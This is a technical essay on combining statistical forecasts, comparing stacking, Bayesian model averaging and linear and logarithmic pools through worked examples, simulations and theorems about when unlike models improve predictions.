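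In Clarke's table, Bayesian model averaging barely improves on choosing one model. Its weights tend to concentrate on the model closest to the truth, which is model 123 under truths B, C and D, so it makes little use of the variables that the other models contribute. It does better than stacking under D because the other models have nothing to contribute there.

### Surrounding the truth

In Clarke's geometric description, the weighted averages of a list of models fill the space between them, as a triangle fills the space between its corners. Stacking does well if the truth lies in or near that space but away from the corners. Bayesian model averaging does better if the truth lies on or near a corner.

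Three further simulations vary the list of models instead of the truth. None of the lists contains the true process.

- *Density.* The true process has five variables. Each model replaces one of them with its square, and the lists hold three, four or five such models.
- *Bracketing.* The true process is the sum of variables 1 and 2. One pair of models has variable 1 right but replaces variable 2 with either its signed square root or its square, which Clarke treats as lying on either side of it. Another pair does the same with the roles reversed. The last list contains all four models.
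- *Complexity.* The true process has six terms, the squares and products of three variables. Every list has six models, and every model is four terms away from the truth, but the models have eight, six or four terms.

Clarke tried four versions of stacking. The table uses the one with non-negative weights that sum to one, optimised under both restrictions.

| Simulation | Lists compared | Bayesian model averaging | Stacking |
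|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 3, 4, 5 models | 0.37, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.31, 0.25, 0.21 |
| Bracketing | one pair, other pair, both | 2.53, 2.21, 0.98 | 2.46, 2.15, 0.88 |
| Complexity | 8, 6, 4 terms per model | 0.19, 0.74, 1.61 | 0.14, 0.44, 1.03 |

In the density simulation, any two models differ by four terms and each differs from the truth by two, regardless of how many models are listed. Stacking's risk still falls by a third as the list grows from three models to five, because more models surround the truth. In the bracketing simulation, combining the pairs cuts the risk by more than half. Some of that reduction must come from each pair getting right what the other gets wrong.

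Clarke also reports, without giving the figures, that adding more models to the bracketing list lowered the risk only if they bounded the truth, and that adding models very different from the true process could raise it. This counts against a rule that rewards difference alone.

These simulations show that a good list of models helps stacking. They compare stacking with Bayesian model averaging, not with a single chosen model, so they don't directly measure its gain over the best model in the list.

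### Spreading the models apart

A fourth simulation comes closest to testing dissimilarity. It uses two lists of five models that Clarke considers equivalent in explanatory power. No two models in the spread-out list share a term, while four of the five in the overlapping list contain variables 1, 2 and 3. The true process is either the sum of those three variables, which is on both lists, or the same sum with one variable raised to the power 0.8 and another to 1.2, which is on neither.

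| Method | Truth on the lists: spread out | Truth on the lists: overlapping | Truth off the lists: spread out | Truth off the lists: overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.043 | 0.043 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Stacking, optimised | 0.045 | 0.048 | 6.03 | 6.17 |
| Stacking, truncated | 0.412 | 0.043 | 4.53 | 6.22 |

The truncated version allows negative weights at first, then sets them to zero and rescales the rest. When the truth is off the lists, all four versions of stacking do better with the spread-out models, though the gain is 27% for truncated stacking and only about 2% for optimised stacking. Clarke gives Breiman's explanation that the overlapping models are too close together. When a modest change in the true process puts the truth on the lists, three of the four versions do worse with the spread-out models, and the truncated version has almost ten times the risk.

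Clarke advises spreading the models out "subject to generating the same span," where the span is the set of all forecasts that some weighting of the models can produce. This condition rules out getting distance by adding models that point in a useless direction. Clarke recommends starting with a broad, well-separated list and stacking it, then using the accumulating data to narrow the search to one region, and switching to Bayesian model averaging once the remaining models are close to the truth. The advice seems sensible because someone who doesn't know where the truth lies has a better chance of surrounding it with a widely spaced list. That doesn't imply that a more widely spaced list will gain more in any particular case.

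The results are narrow, as Clarke warns, for several reasons. The simulations use regressions whose variables, coefficients and noise all vary by similar amounts. When variables are correlated, counting terms may be a serious oversimplification. The size and type of the missing term also matter. In another set of simulations, the candidates were all the regressions that could be built from four variables, and the true process had one extra term. When that term was a signed square root, truncated stacking had 2.44 times the risk of Bayesian model averaging if the term's coefficient was in the smallest tenth, and 0.71 times if it was in the largest tenth. When the extra term was a square, the ratio was 2.85 for the smallest tenth and still 1.02 for the largest.

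Cui and Yang build the list differently, by proposing new regressions that add, drop or swap variables. They judge each proposal by how much it reduces the error on separate validation data once all the weights have been optimised again. Distance from the existing models affects the decision only through that reduction. The resulting average had a lower test error than all six selection methods on 26 of 32 real data sets. For data sets with many variables, the median reduction was 7.5% against the lasso, a regression method that sets small coefficients to zero, and between 14% and 21% against the other five. Because these results compare averaging with selection, they are better evidence than the geometric simulations are that averaging a well-built list of unlike models can help.

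### Independent point forecasts

In *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, Le and Clarke (2017) called Breiman's intuition about which models to stack "only partially correct". They consider the case where a true process exists but is too complicated to write down. They argue that in this case it matters that the models' forecasts are linearly independent, meaning that no forecast is a weighted sum of the others. Also requiring the forecasts to be uncorrelated doesn't reduce the stacking error.

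By their theorem, the lowest squared error stacking can reach on held-out data depends only on the span of the models. Suppose the true process is $X_1+X_2$. A list containing the forecasts $X_1$ and $X_2$ has the same span as one containing the nearly identical forecasts $X_1$ and $X_1+0.01X_2$. Both lists can reproduce the truth exactly, the second with weights of −99 and 100, so the distance between the forecasts does not affect the lowest error stacking can reach.

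The theorem requires that the weights be free to take any sum, and Le and Clarke point out that it can fail if they must sum to one. With non-negative weights that sum to one and independent variables of variance 1, the well-separated list can get its mean squared error down to 0.5, while the near-duplicates can't get below 0.98. But with free weights, if the weight of 100 is off by 1, the forecast is off by $X_1$. So distance matters here partly because forecasters, with good reason, restrict the weights.

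Le and Clarke favour dropping the restriction that the weights sum to one. In their example of two uncorrelated models, the restriction gives each model a weight of 1/2 and makes the forecast half the size it should be. But when they predicted soil moisture in a Nebraska field and the area burned by forest fires, the weights that predicted best on new data summed to about one anyway.

They don't expect independence to help when nobody can conceive of a true process, as they think is the case for soil moisture. They conjecture that it is probably enough for the models to be "genuinely different", and support this by analogy with an earlier example.

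All of this concerns point forecasts and squared error. Yao and colleagues credit both articles with inspiring their theory, but they argue that correlations between the models' mean predictions can't summarise how whole predictive distributions relate. Two models might both forecast a mean of 8 millimetres of rain, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 4. Averaging their point forecasts changes nothing, but the pooled distribution can still have a better log score than either model's.

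## Two predictive distributions: the same divergence, different gains

With squared error, a forecaster can compute the gain over the average member from the forecasts alone. With the log score and a linear pool of distributions, even that gain usually depends on the outcome, and comparing the forecasts cannot reveal the gain over the best member. In *Appendices to Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking*, Yao, Pirš and colleagues give a small example that readers can check by hand.

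Model M1 spreads 99% of its probability evenly between −4 and 0 and the remaining 1% evenly between 0 and 2. Model M2 does the reverse, with 99% on the right interval and 1% on the left. The KL divergence between them is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}=0.98\ln 99=4.50\text{ nats}$$

The divergence is the same in both directions. The intervals' different widths cancel because both models spread their probability evenly within each interval. This is a very large disagreement compared with the two rain models, whose forecasts of 80% and 40% were less than 0.4 nats apart.

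### Moving the truth while the models stand still

In the appendix, the outcomes fall evenly between −3 and 1, so three quarters of them land in the left interval. Call that share $q$ and let it vary. A linear pool with weight $w$ on M1 gives the left interval a probability of $s=0.01+0.98w$, and its expected gain over M1 is

$$q\ln\frac{s}{0.99}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-s}{0.01}$$

The best pool matches the true probabilities, so $s=q$. For $q=0.75$ that takes a weight of 0.74/0.98 = 0.755 on M1, the value that Yao and colleagues report. The gain is then 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.99) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.01) = −0.2082 + 0.8047, or about 0.60 nats. On three outcomes out of four, the pool scores 0.28 lower than M1. On the fourth it scores 3.22 higher, because M1 gave that interval almost no probability.

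| Share of outcomes on the left ($q$) | Divergence between M1 and M2 | Best weight on M1 | Gain over best member, best weights | Gain over best member, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.500 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.75 | 4.50 | 0.755 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.908 | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| 0.99 | 4.50 | 1 | 0 | −0.64 |

A gain of 1.61 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability density at the actual outcomes is about five times as high for the pool as for the best member. In the last row, the pool can't improve on M1, because M1 already has the shares right. The models and their divergence are the same in every row.

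The equal-weight pool puts half its probability on each interval, and its gain over the average member is ln(0.5/√(0.99 × 0.01)) = 1.61 nats wherever the outcome falls. M1's expected score is higher than the members' mean by $(q-0.5)\ln 99$, which is 0 at $q=0.5$ and 2.25 at $q=0.99$. The difference between these two amounts gives the last column. Once $q$ passes 0.85, the equal-weight pool has a lower expected score than M1. As with squared error, a difference in skill between the members offsets the benefit of their disagreement.

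The gain over the best member equals the truth's KL divergence from the best member minus the truth's KL divergence from the pool. When the outcomes are spread evenly between −3 and 1, these divergences are 0.99 and 0.39 nats, which gives the gain of 0.60 in the table. The pool still scores 0.39 nats worse than the true distribution would, because both models put probability on values below −3 and above 1, where no outcomes fall.

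Replacing KL divergence with another distance between the forecasts doesn't help. If one model is exactly right, as under Clarke's truth A, the gain over the best member is zero however far apart the forecasts are. So no distance computed from the forecasts alone, however large, guarantees such a gain.

### A small divergence and a large gain

The mismatch also runs the other way. Suppose two models agree completely about 99.8% of the probability and disagree about two extreme intervals, one in each tail. One model gives the lower tail 0.0019 and the upper tail 0.0001, and the other gives them 0.0001 and 0.0019. Their divergence is

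$$0.0019\ln 19-0.0001\ln 19=0.0018\ln 19=0.005\text{ nats}$$

By this measure they are nearly the same model. Now suppose that every outcome lands in one of the tails, half in each. The equal-weight pool gives each tail 0.001, and its gain over either model is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0019}+0.5\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001}=-0.32+1.15=0.83\text{ nats}$$

This gain is larger than the gain from M1 and M2 at $q=0.75$, even though the divergence between the two models here is about 850 times smaller.

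This case is extreme, because every outcome lands in the tails, while both models give the tails a probability of 1 in 500. But the gain can exceed the divergence with far fewer tail outcomes. If a share $t$ of the outcomes lands in the tails, half on each side, the gain is $0.83t$ nats. When $t$ is 1 in 500, as both models predict, the gain is 0.0017 nats, a third of the divergence. It exceeds the divergence once $t$ passes 0.64%, a little over three times what both models predict. When $t$ is 10%, the gain is 0.083 nats, sixteen times the divergence.

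KL divergence doesn't capture this because it weights each disagreement by the probability the models assign to the event. If two models both give an event a probability near zero, those probabilities can differ by a factor of 19 and add almost nothing to the divergence. The difference affects the models' scores if the event happens more often than they predict.

### Predictions where no outcome falls

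We can also change the divergence without changing the gain, by altering the models' densities only where no outcome falls. In the appendix's example, every outcome is between −3 and 1. M1 places 0.2525 of its probability outside that range and M2 places 0.4975 there. We can rearrange the probability outside the range and leave both densities inside it unchanged.

- Both models spread their outside probability evenly over the same two stretches, from −4 to −3 and from 1 to 2. The divergence falls from 4.50 to 3.22 nats if outcomes follow M1, and to 2.58 if they follow M2.
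- M1 moves all of its outside probability below −3, and M2 moves all of its own above 1. Each model now rules out something that the other allows, and the divergence is infinite in both directions.

In both cases the best weight on M1 is 0.755 and the gain is 0.60 nats, because the log score of a linear pool depends only on the densities at outcomes that occur. A modeller could rearrange the predicted probability among outcomes that never occur and give the divergence any value from 3.22 to infinity without changing the gain from averaging.

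In a related variation in the appendix, the gain does change. If M2's right-hand block shrinks from the interval (0, 2) to (0, 1), M2's density doubles where the right-hand outcomes fall. The best weight on M1 barely moves, from 0.755 to 0.751. The gain rises from 0.60 to 0.77, an increase of roughly a quarter of ln 2, because a quarter of the outcomes receive about twice the density. The divergence from M1 to M2 becomes infinite, since M2 now gives no probability to values between 1 and 2. So the divergence also changes, but by an amount unrelated to the change in the gain.

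### Where the rule of thumb works

The forecasters' rule still has some value. Yao and colleagues also fix the truth at $q=0.75$ and vary the models, replacing the 1% that each model puts on its unfavoured interval with $d$. M1 then gives the left interval $1-d$ and M2 gives it $d$. As $d$ grows towards 0.5, the models become more alike, and their divergence is $(1-2d)\ln\frac{1-d}{d}$.

| Share $d$ | Divergence between M1 and M2 | Best weight on M1 | Gain over best member |
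|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.89 | 0.751 | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 4.50 | 0.755 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.778 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.813 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.917 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |

Divergence and gain fall together, consistent with the rule. When the truth stays fixed and the models approach each other symmetrically, the better model also becomes less overconfident, so averaging has less to correct.

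The weights in the table follow from the same argument as before. The pool gives the left interval $d+w(1-2d)$, and setting this equal to 0.75 gives

$$w=\frac{0.75-d}{1-2d}$$

This weight reaches 1 when $0.75-d=1-2d$, which is at $d=0.25$. Beyond that point, M1 gives the left interval less than 75% and M2 gives it even less, so any weight on M2 moves the forecast further from the truth. The best weight therefore stays at 1 until $d=0.5$, where the models become identical and the weight no longer matters. The appendix incorrectly gives the threshold as 1/3, which is where M1's density becomes flat from −4 to 2, but this flatness doesn't affect the weight. At $d=0.3$, for example, M1 gives the left interval 70% and M2 gives it 30%, so including M2 makes the forecast worse when the truth is 75%. At $d=0.25$, the models are still 0.55 nats apart, further than the two rain models, but averaging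 them doesn't improve the forecast.

Yao and colleagues use the same family of models to compare stacking with a version of Bayesian model averaging that turns each model's expected log score into a weight. After ten observations, the averaging method's weight on M1 falls from almost exactly 1 at $d=0.01$ to 0.73 at $d=0.45$, while the best weight rises from 0.755 to 1. The averaging weights depend on how badly M2 does on the left interval, where its density is close to zero when $d$ is small, whereas the stacking weights depend mostly on how often each model is better.

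There are also a few general results that favour the rule, or a version of it.

If the truth is a weighted average of the two models, the gain over the best member can't exceed half the larger of their two divergences. The ideal pool is then the truth itself, and its divergence from M1 is at most M2's weight times M2's divergence from M1. The same holds with the models exchanged, and at least one of the two weights is no more than a half. So in this case, two models with a tiny divergence have little to gain from averaging. The limit doesn't apply to the tail example because the truth there is nothing like either model or any average of them.

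A limit that holds under every truth needs a stricter kind of closeness. Suppose that neither model's density is ever more than $R$ times the other's, at any outcome. Take the model that has at least half the weight. The pool's density is at most $(1+R)/2$ times that model's density, so the gain over it, and therefore over the best member, is at most

$$\ln\frac{1+R}{2}$$

If the densities never differ by more than 10%, averaging can't gain more than 0.05 nats, whatever the outcome. For the models that disagree in the tails, $R$ is 19 and the limit is 2.30 nats, even though their divergence is 0.005. The largest disagreement limits the gain, whereas KL divergence measures the average disagreement. Many ordinary forecasts have no such limit. For example, two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and different centres have a density ratio that grows without bound in the tails.

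The last result gives a reason to prefer unlike models even without knowing the truth. An equal-weight pool of two models gives every outcome at least half the density that the better model gives it, so whatever the models and the truth, the pool can't score more than ln 2 = 0.69 nats below the better model. The loss of 0.64 in the first table is close to this limit. The possible gain has no such limit. At $q=0.5$ it is 1.61 nats when $d$ is 0.01 and 2.76 when $d$ is 0.001. A more unlike pair therefore has nearly the same worst case and a better best case. Whether choosing such a pair helps on average depends on how often the truth falls between the models, which again can't be determined from the forecasts.

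### The average for which divergence is the right measure

For one kind of average, the divergence between predictions gives the gain over the average member exactly, whatever the outcome. The normalised geometric average, or logarithmic pool, multiplies the members' probabilities together instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents, and rescales the result to sum to one:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i},\qquad Z=\sum_y\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

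The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln p^*(y)-\sum_i w_i\ln p_i(y)=-\ln Z$$

The left side is the gain over the average member when the outcome is $y$, and the right side doesn't contain $y$. The gain is therefore the same for every outcome. Averaging the left side over outcomes drawn from $p^*$ itself can't change a constant, but by definition it turns the left side into a weighted sum of KL divergences, so

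$$-\ln Z=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_i)$$

In log score, the geometric average's gain over the average member equals the weighted average divergence from it to its members. This is the counterpart of the squared-error identity.

Heskes, in *Selecting Weighting Factors in Logarithmic Opinion Pools*, had already extended the squared-error account of model averaging to logarithmic pools, using KL divergence to measure error. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove a more general version. They pair each scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts with its own kind of average, such as the linear pool for the Brier score and the geometric average for the log score. Each average beats its members' average score by the same amount whatever the outcome, and no other forecast guarantees as large a gain. In their illustration,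 an agent pays several experts according to their scores, receives the score of the combined forecast, and makes the same profit on every outcome.

Under the log score, the linear pool's gain over the average member varies with the outcome, as it did for the rain models. For this reason, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) call that gain "dependency" rather than "diversity" in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. The geometric average of the two rain forecasts is 62%, close to the linear pool's 60%, but its gain is the same whether or not it rains.

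| Average of 80% and 40% | Gain over average member if it rains | If it stays dry | Expected, when it rains on 75% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.059 | 0.144 | 0.080 |
| Geometric average | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

The contrast is sharper when one member is very confident. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasts, 0.1% and 50%, whose geometric average is about 3%. Their linear pool is 25%. The linear pool gains 2.42 nats over the average member if the event happens, but only 0.06 if it doesn't. The geometric average gains 0.32 either way.

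The geometric average is steadier, but it can score much further below the better forecast. If the event happens, the linear pool scores 0.69 nats below the better forecast, within the ln 2 limit, while the geometric average scores 2.79 below it. If any member gives an outcome zero probability, so does the geometric average, whatever the other members forecast, and its score is minus infinity if that outcome happens.

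M1 and M2 don't show the difference between the two averages because they mirror each other. With equal weights, both averages put half the probability on each interval, which is why the linear pool's gain of 1.61 nats over the average member was the same on both sides. Changing the models' predictions outside the range of the outcomes did not affect the linear pool's gain, but it does affect the geometric average's. When both models spread their outside probability over the same stretches, the geometric average's equal-weight gain over the average member falls from 1.61 to 0.74 nats. When each model puts no probability on the stretch where the other has put its outside probability, the gain rises to 2.08 nats. Rescaling moves probability from values where the models conflict to values where they agree, so disagreement about values that never occur still changes the forecast for values that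 do.

*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* explains the difference between the two averages by the asymmetry of KL divergence. The geometric average minimizes the weighted divergence from the combined forecast to the members, while the linear pool minimizes the weighted divergence from the members to the combined forecast. The direction matters most when one model assigns positive probability to an outcome that another assigns zero.

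So a divergence between predictions exactly measures the geometric average's gain over the average member. Yao and colleagues' objection still stands, because it concerns the gain over the best member, which a gap in skill can cancel even with a geometric average. In the rain example, the equal-weight geometric average has an expected score of −0.600, below model A's −0.570.

### Weights that a divergence helps to choose

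*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) proposes weights that do well in small samples. The divergence it uses is a distance between two lists of weights, not between the models' predictions, so the method doesn't contradict the conclusion here, though its name could easily suggest that it does.

The method begins with each model's optimism, which is the amount by which its log score on the data used to fit it exceeds its score on new data. Vassend estimates this by cross-validation. Each model then gets a reference weight $w_k^{op}$ proportional to $e^{-\text{optimism}}$, so that a model which overfits starts with less. The final weights minimise

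$$\sum_k w_k\ln\frac{w_k}{w_k^{op}}-\sum_i\ln\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i)$$

Here $p_k(y_i)$ is the density that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ after fitting to all the data. The left-hand sum is the KL divergence from the final weights to the reference weights. The right-hand sum, with its minus sign, is the linear pool's log loss on the data. Differences between the models affect the formula's value only through how well their average fits.

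M1 and M2 are not fitted to the data, so their expected optimism is zero and their reference weights are equal. After four outcomes, three of them on the left, stacking gives M1 a weight of 0.755, while Vassend's formula gives it 0.707. After forty outcomes in the same proportions, the formula gives 0.750. The divergence pulls the weights towards their reference values, and this effect weakens as data accumulate.

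Vassend also explains why the penalty should be KL divergence. When all the weight must go on a single model, it should go on the same one that the standard selection rule picks, which adds a model's optimism to its loss. Within a broad family of penalties, only KL divergence with a coefficient of exactly one always meets that condition.

The main simulation uses linear regressions with twenty explanatory variables. Ten candidate models each contain between one and five variables chosen at random, and the training samples range from 10 to 200 observations. Vassend repeated this 1,000 times for each of four kinds of true process and compared the errors of three methods on new data: divergence-based weights, weights calculated from each model's own score, and stacking. For very small samples, the divergence-based and score-based weights both did substantially better than stacking. For larger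 samples, the divergence-based weights and stacking did equally well, and both beat the score-based weights. In a separate check that held the true process and the models fixed, the divergence-based weights varied less from one sample to the next than the weights from the other two methods, at every sample size.

A Bayesian version of the experiment used fifteen variables. When each model contained only one variable, so that every model was badly wrong, the new method beat stacking in small samples and matched it in large ones. When the models were nested and one of them was true, all the methods did about equally well with more than 25 observations.

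The results seem to depend heavily on the reference weights. In the regression experiment, the predictions became much worse when equal reference weights replaced the optimism-based ones. Doubling the coefficient on the divergence helped in small samples and hurt in larger ones.

Vassend also tested the method on twelve public data sets, averaging six types of classifier, such as random forests and logistic regression. The method had the best log loss on nine. Its mean loss was 0.337, against 0.341 for stacking with the log score, so the advantage is consistent but small. On the largest data set, with about 30,000 people, a gradient-boosting model that combined the six sets of predictions non-linearly did clearly better, with a loss of 0.312 against 0.326.

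These comparisons are all between ways of averaging. The table of results has no column for the best single classifier, and none of the experiments varies how much the candidate models differ. The results support a particular way of estimating weights from little data, but they don't show whether unlike models are worth averaging.

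## Local separation: measuring where each model predicts best

Averaging M1 with M2 gained from 0 to 1.61 nats over the better model while their divergence stayed at 4.50, because the gain also depends on where the outcomes fall. In 2021, Yao and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for this. It depends on which model gave each outcome the highest density, and by how much.

### Winning regions and margins

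An input is anything the forecaster knows beforehand, such as the season. With $p_k(y\mid x)$ for the density that model $k$ gives to outcome $y$ at input $x$, the model's winning region, where it beats every other model, is

$$\mathcal{J}_k=\{(x,y):\ p_k(y\mid x)>p_{k'}(y\mid x)\ \text{ for all } k'\neq k\}$$

A model's winning probability, $\Pr(\mathcal{J}_k)$, is the share of outcomes from the true process that fall in its region. M1 wins on the left interval and M2 on the right, so their winning probabilities are $q$ and $1-q$. In the rain example, model A (80%) wins when it rains, which is 75% of the time. Model B (40%) is the worse model but wins on the 25% of days that stay dry.

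The winner's margin is the log of its density minus the log of the runner-up's. Yao and colleagues call a list of models locally separable, with margin $L$ and exception share $\epsilon$, if

$$\Pr(\text{margin}<L)\le\epsilon$$

where the probability is again over the true process. If $L$ is 2.3 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the winner's density is at least ten times that of every rival on 95% of outcomes.

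For M1 and M2 the density ratio is 99 on both intervals, so $L$ is ln 99 = 4.60 with no exceptions. The rain models are much closer together. A's margin is ln 2 = 0.69 on a rainy day and B's is ln 3 = 1.10 on a dry day, so $L$ is only 0.69 when $\epsilon = 0$.

### Stacking weights as winning probabilities

Yao and colleagues prove four theorems about models that meet this condition. All four concern ideal weights.

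The first is that the ideal stacking weights are close to the winning probabilities. To see why, take an outcome that model $k$ wins by a wide margin. The other models add almost nothing to the pool's density there, so the pool's log score is roughly $\log w_k+\log p_k$. Averaging over all outcomes gives

$$\sum_k \Pr(\mathcal{J}_k)\log w_k+\text{a constant}$$

This is the expected log score of a forecast of which model will win, with the weights as the forecast probabilities. The true probabilities maximize this score, so the best weights are $w_k=\Pr(\mathcal{J}_k)$.

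Using the winning probabilities as weights gives a score within order $\epsilon+e^{-L}$ of the ideal weights' score, though the weights themselves may not be close. The constant in this bound grows when any model's weight is small. For M1 and M2 at $q=0.75$, the proof bounds the loss at 0.07 nats, and the actual loss from using 0.75 instead of 0.755 is 0.00007. For the rain models, the margins are narrow and the approximation is poorer. Model A wins on 75% of days, but its ideal weight is 7/8. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 still beat model A alone, but by 0.001 nats instead of the 0.007 that the ideal weights gain.

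The second theorem covers models that stacking ignores. If a model's ideal weight is zero, its winning probability is at most $e^{-L}+\epsilon$. The reason is that shifting a sliver of weight to the ignored model changes the expected score at a rate of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_{\text{ignored}}}{p_{\text{pool}}}\right]-1$$

which can't be positive if zero is the best weight. But wherever the ignored model wins by $L$, its density is at least $e^L$ times the pool's, because a pool's density never exceeds that of its highest member. Such outcomes must therefore make up no more than $e^{-L}$ of the total.

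With a margin of 4.60, a model that gets no weight wins at most 1% of outcomes, but with narrow margins it can win a lot more. When M1 and M2 each put 25% on their unfavoured interval and $q$ is 0.75, M2 wins a quarter of all outcomes and still gets no weight. The theorem allows this because its limit is then one third. Yao later made the stronger claim that a model which beats all others on some subset of the data gets a non-zero weight however badly it fits elsewhere, but M2 is an exception in this example.

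### How much stacking gains over the best model

The third theorem is the one that bears on choosing between averaging and selection. Let $\rho$ be the largest winning probability and $K$ the number of models. The gain over the best member is at least about

$$L(1-\rho)(1-\epsilon)-\log K$$

or zero, if this is negative.

The proof weighs a benefit against a cost. The benefit comes from outcomes on which some other model beats the best member, because the pool contains that other model. Call the average lead of the winner over the best member $S$, counting the lead as zero when the best member itself wins. The cost comes from not knowing in advance who will win, so that the winner gets only part of the weight. With winning probabilities as weights, this costs at most the entropy of the winning probabilities,

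$$H=-\sum_k \Pr(\mathcal{J}_k)\log\Pr(\mathcal{J}_k)$$

So the gain is at least $S-H$. The theorem replaces $S$ with a lower bound, roughly $L$ times the share of outcomes that the most frequent winner loses, and $H$ with its maximum, $\log K$. In the appendix, Yao and colleagues give a tighter version, which replaces $H$ with the largest entropy possible for a given $\rho$.

There is an upper limit too. The pool never gives an outcome more density than the winner does, so the gain can't exceed $S$.

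The published bound also has an error term of order $e^{-L}+\epsilon$. A forecaster can ignore this term when there are no exceptions, because the proof's approximation omits the losing models' contributions to the pool, which can only raise the pool's score.

At $q=0.75$, M1 and M2 have $L=4.60$ and $\rho=0.75$. The simple bound is 4.60 × 0.25 − 0.69 = 0.46 nats, and the tighter bound is 0.59 nats. The actual gain is 0.60 nats.

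| Share of outcomes on the left ($q$) | Largest winning probability ($\rho$) | Simple bound | Tighter bound | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tighter bound works very well here and, unlike the divergence, changes from row to row as the gain does. But M1 and M2 are an easy case, with the same wide margin on every outcome. If each model puts 10% on its unfavoured interval instead of 1%, $L$ falls to 2.20 and both bounds are zero at $q=0.75$, though averaging still gains 0.09 nats. Both bounds are also zero for the rain models, where the gain is 0.007.

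The penalty term grows with the number of models. With eight models it is log 8, or 2.08, so the simple bound is useless unless $L(1-\rho)$ is above 2.08. Even if the eight win equally often, the winner's density must be about 11 times every rival's on practically every outcome. If one model wins half the time, the factor is 64, or 28 with the tighter bound. For comparison, if two normal forecasts have the same standard deviation, the density of one at its own centre is 11 times the other's only when their centres are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. Models competently fitted to the same data seldom differ by that much on most outcomes, so for a typical list of eight the theorem probably guarantees nothing.

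Near-duplicate models also make the bound useless. If a forecaster replaces M1 with two almost identical copies, each predicting slightly better than the other on half of the left-hand outcomes, stacking still gains 0.60 nats, but the margin is close to zero on three outcomes out of four.

This case also reveals a slip in the published condition. As printed, it counts an outcome as an exception only if the winner beats no rival by $L$, but the proofs require the winner to beat every rival by $L$. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two models. With the two copies and M2, the printed version gives no exceptions, since each copy beats M2 easily, and the simple bound is 4.60 × 0.625 − log 3 = 1.77 nats, almost three times the real gain.

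### Choosing a model for each input

Stacking incurs the penalty $H$ because it combines the models without information about which one will predict best. Sometimes the inputs indicate this. A forecaster who knows that one model is better in winter and another in summer can switch between them, which Yao and colleagues call pointwise selection.

The forecaster can't switch on the basis of the outcome, so this calls for another set of regions. Let $\mathcal{I}_k$ be the set of inputs at which model $k$ has the highest expected log score, and let $\rho_X$ be the largest share of inputs that any one model holds. The condition is also stricter: the model that is best at an input has to beat the others by $L$ on nearly all the outcomes that occur there. By the fourth theorem, pointwise selection then gains at least about

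$$-\log\rho_X$$

over stacking. Where model $k$ is best, stacking gives the outcome roughly $\Pr(\mathcal{I}_k)$ times that model's density, whereas pointwise selection gives it the full density. The difference in log score is $-\log\Pr(\mathcal{I}_k)$, which is never less than $-\log\rho_X$.

Suppose we can tell from the season whether the outcome will fall in M1's interval or M2's, and $q$ is 0.75. The bound is then −ln 0.75 = 0.29 nats, and the actual gain over stacking is 0.55 nats. If the inputs carry no information about which interval it will be, M1 is the best choice at every input, $\rho_X$ is 1 and the bound is zero. So a model can predict many outcomes best and still not be worth switching to.

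Ignoring the losing models understates stacking's score. That approximation helped the third theorem but makes this one less reliable, because when margins are narrow the real gain can be far below $-\log\rho_X$. An example that Yao and colleagues use for a different purpose in the 2021 paper shows how large the gap can be. An input $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an event happens with probability $x$. One model always forecasts 50%. The other forecasts $\sqrt{x}$, which is too high everywhere but uses the input. Their expected log scores are −0.69 and −0.58. The constant forecast is still better for inputs between 0.25 and 0.67, so $\rho_X$ is about 0.58 and $-\log\rho_X$ about 0.55. No forecast can gain that much here, because the true probabilities score −0.50, only 0.08 above the better model.

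Pointwise selection also takes more data, because it has to choose a model at every input, while selection chooses one model overall and stacking estimates $K$ weights. A forecaster with continuous inputs usually sees one outcome at each, which is very little evidence about which model is better there. Yao and colleagues address this with weights that vary by input but shrink towards a common value.

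### Counting wins and counting margins

Once a model predicts better than the others by a wide enough margin, a wider margin hardly changes its stacking weight. The appendix compares stacking to plurality voting and Bayesian model averaging to proportional representation, where every vote in the margin counts.

Suppose models C and D make fixed forecasts. For three of every four outcomes, C assigns a density 20 times D's, and for the fourth, D assigns a density 160,000 times C's.

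| After four outcomes | Weight on C | Weight on D |
|---|---|---|
| Winning probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Stacking | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Bayesian model averaging multiplies the density ratios, so D's one very large win outweighs C's three smaller ones. With more outcomes in the same proportions, D's weight approaches 1. D is also the better single model, because its total log score is higher. The model with the largest stacking weight is therefore not always the one to select, and Yao advises against discarding models just because their stacking weights are small. The stacked forecast here scores 1.70 nats per outcome higher than D.

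Counting margins is right if one of the models is true. Yao shows that a forecaster who believes this, and who uses the posterior model probabilities to predict the future, maximises the expected log score by using those probabilities as weights, so the two methods agree. They differ when no model is true, as with C and D, where the large margin is evidence that C is badly wrong about one outcome in four but not that D is right about the rest.

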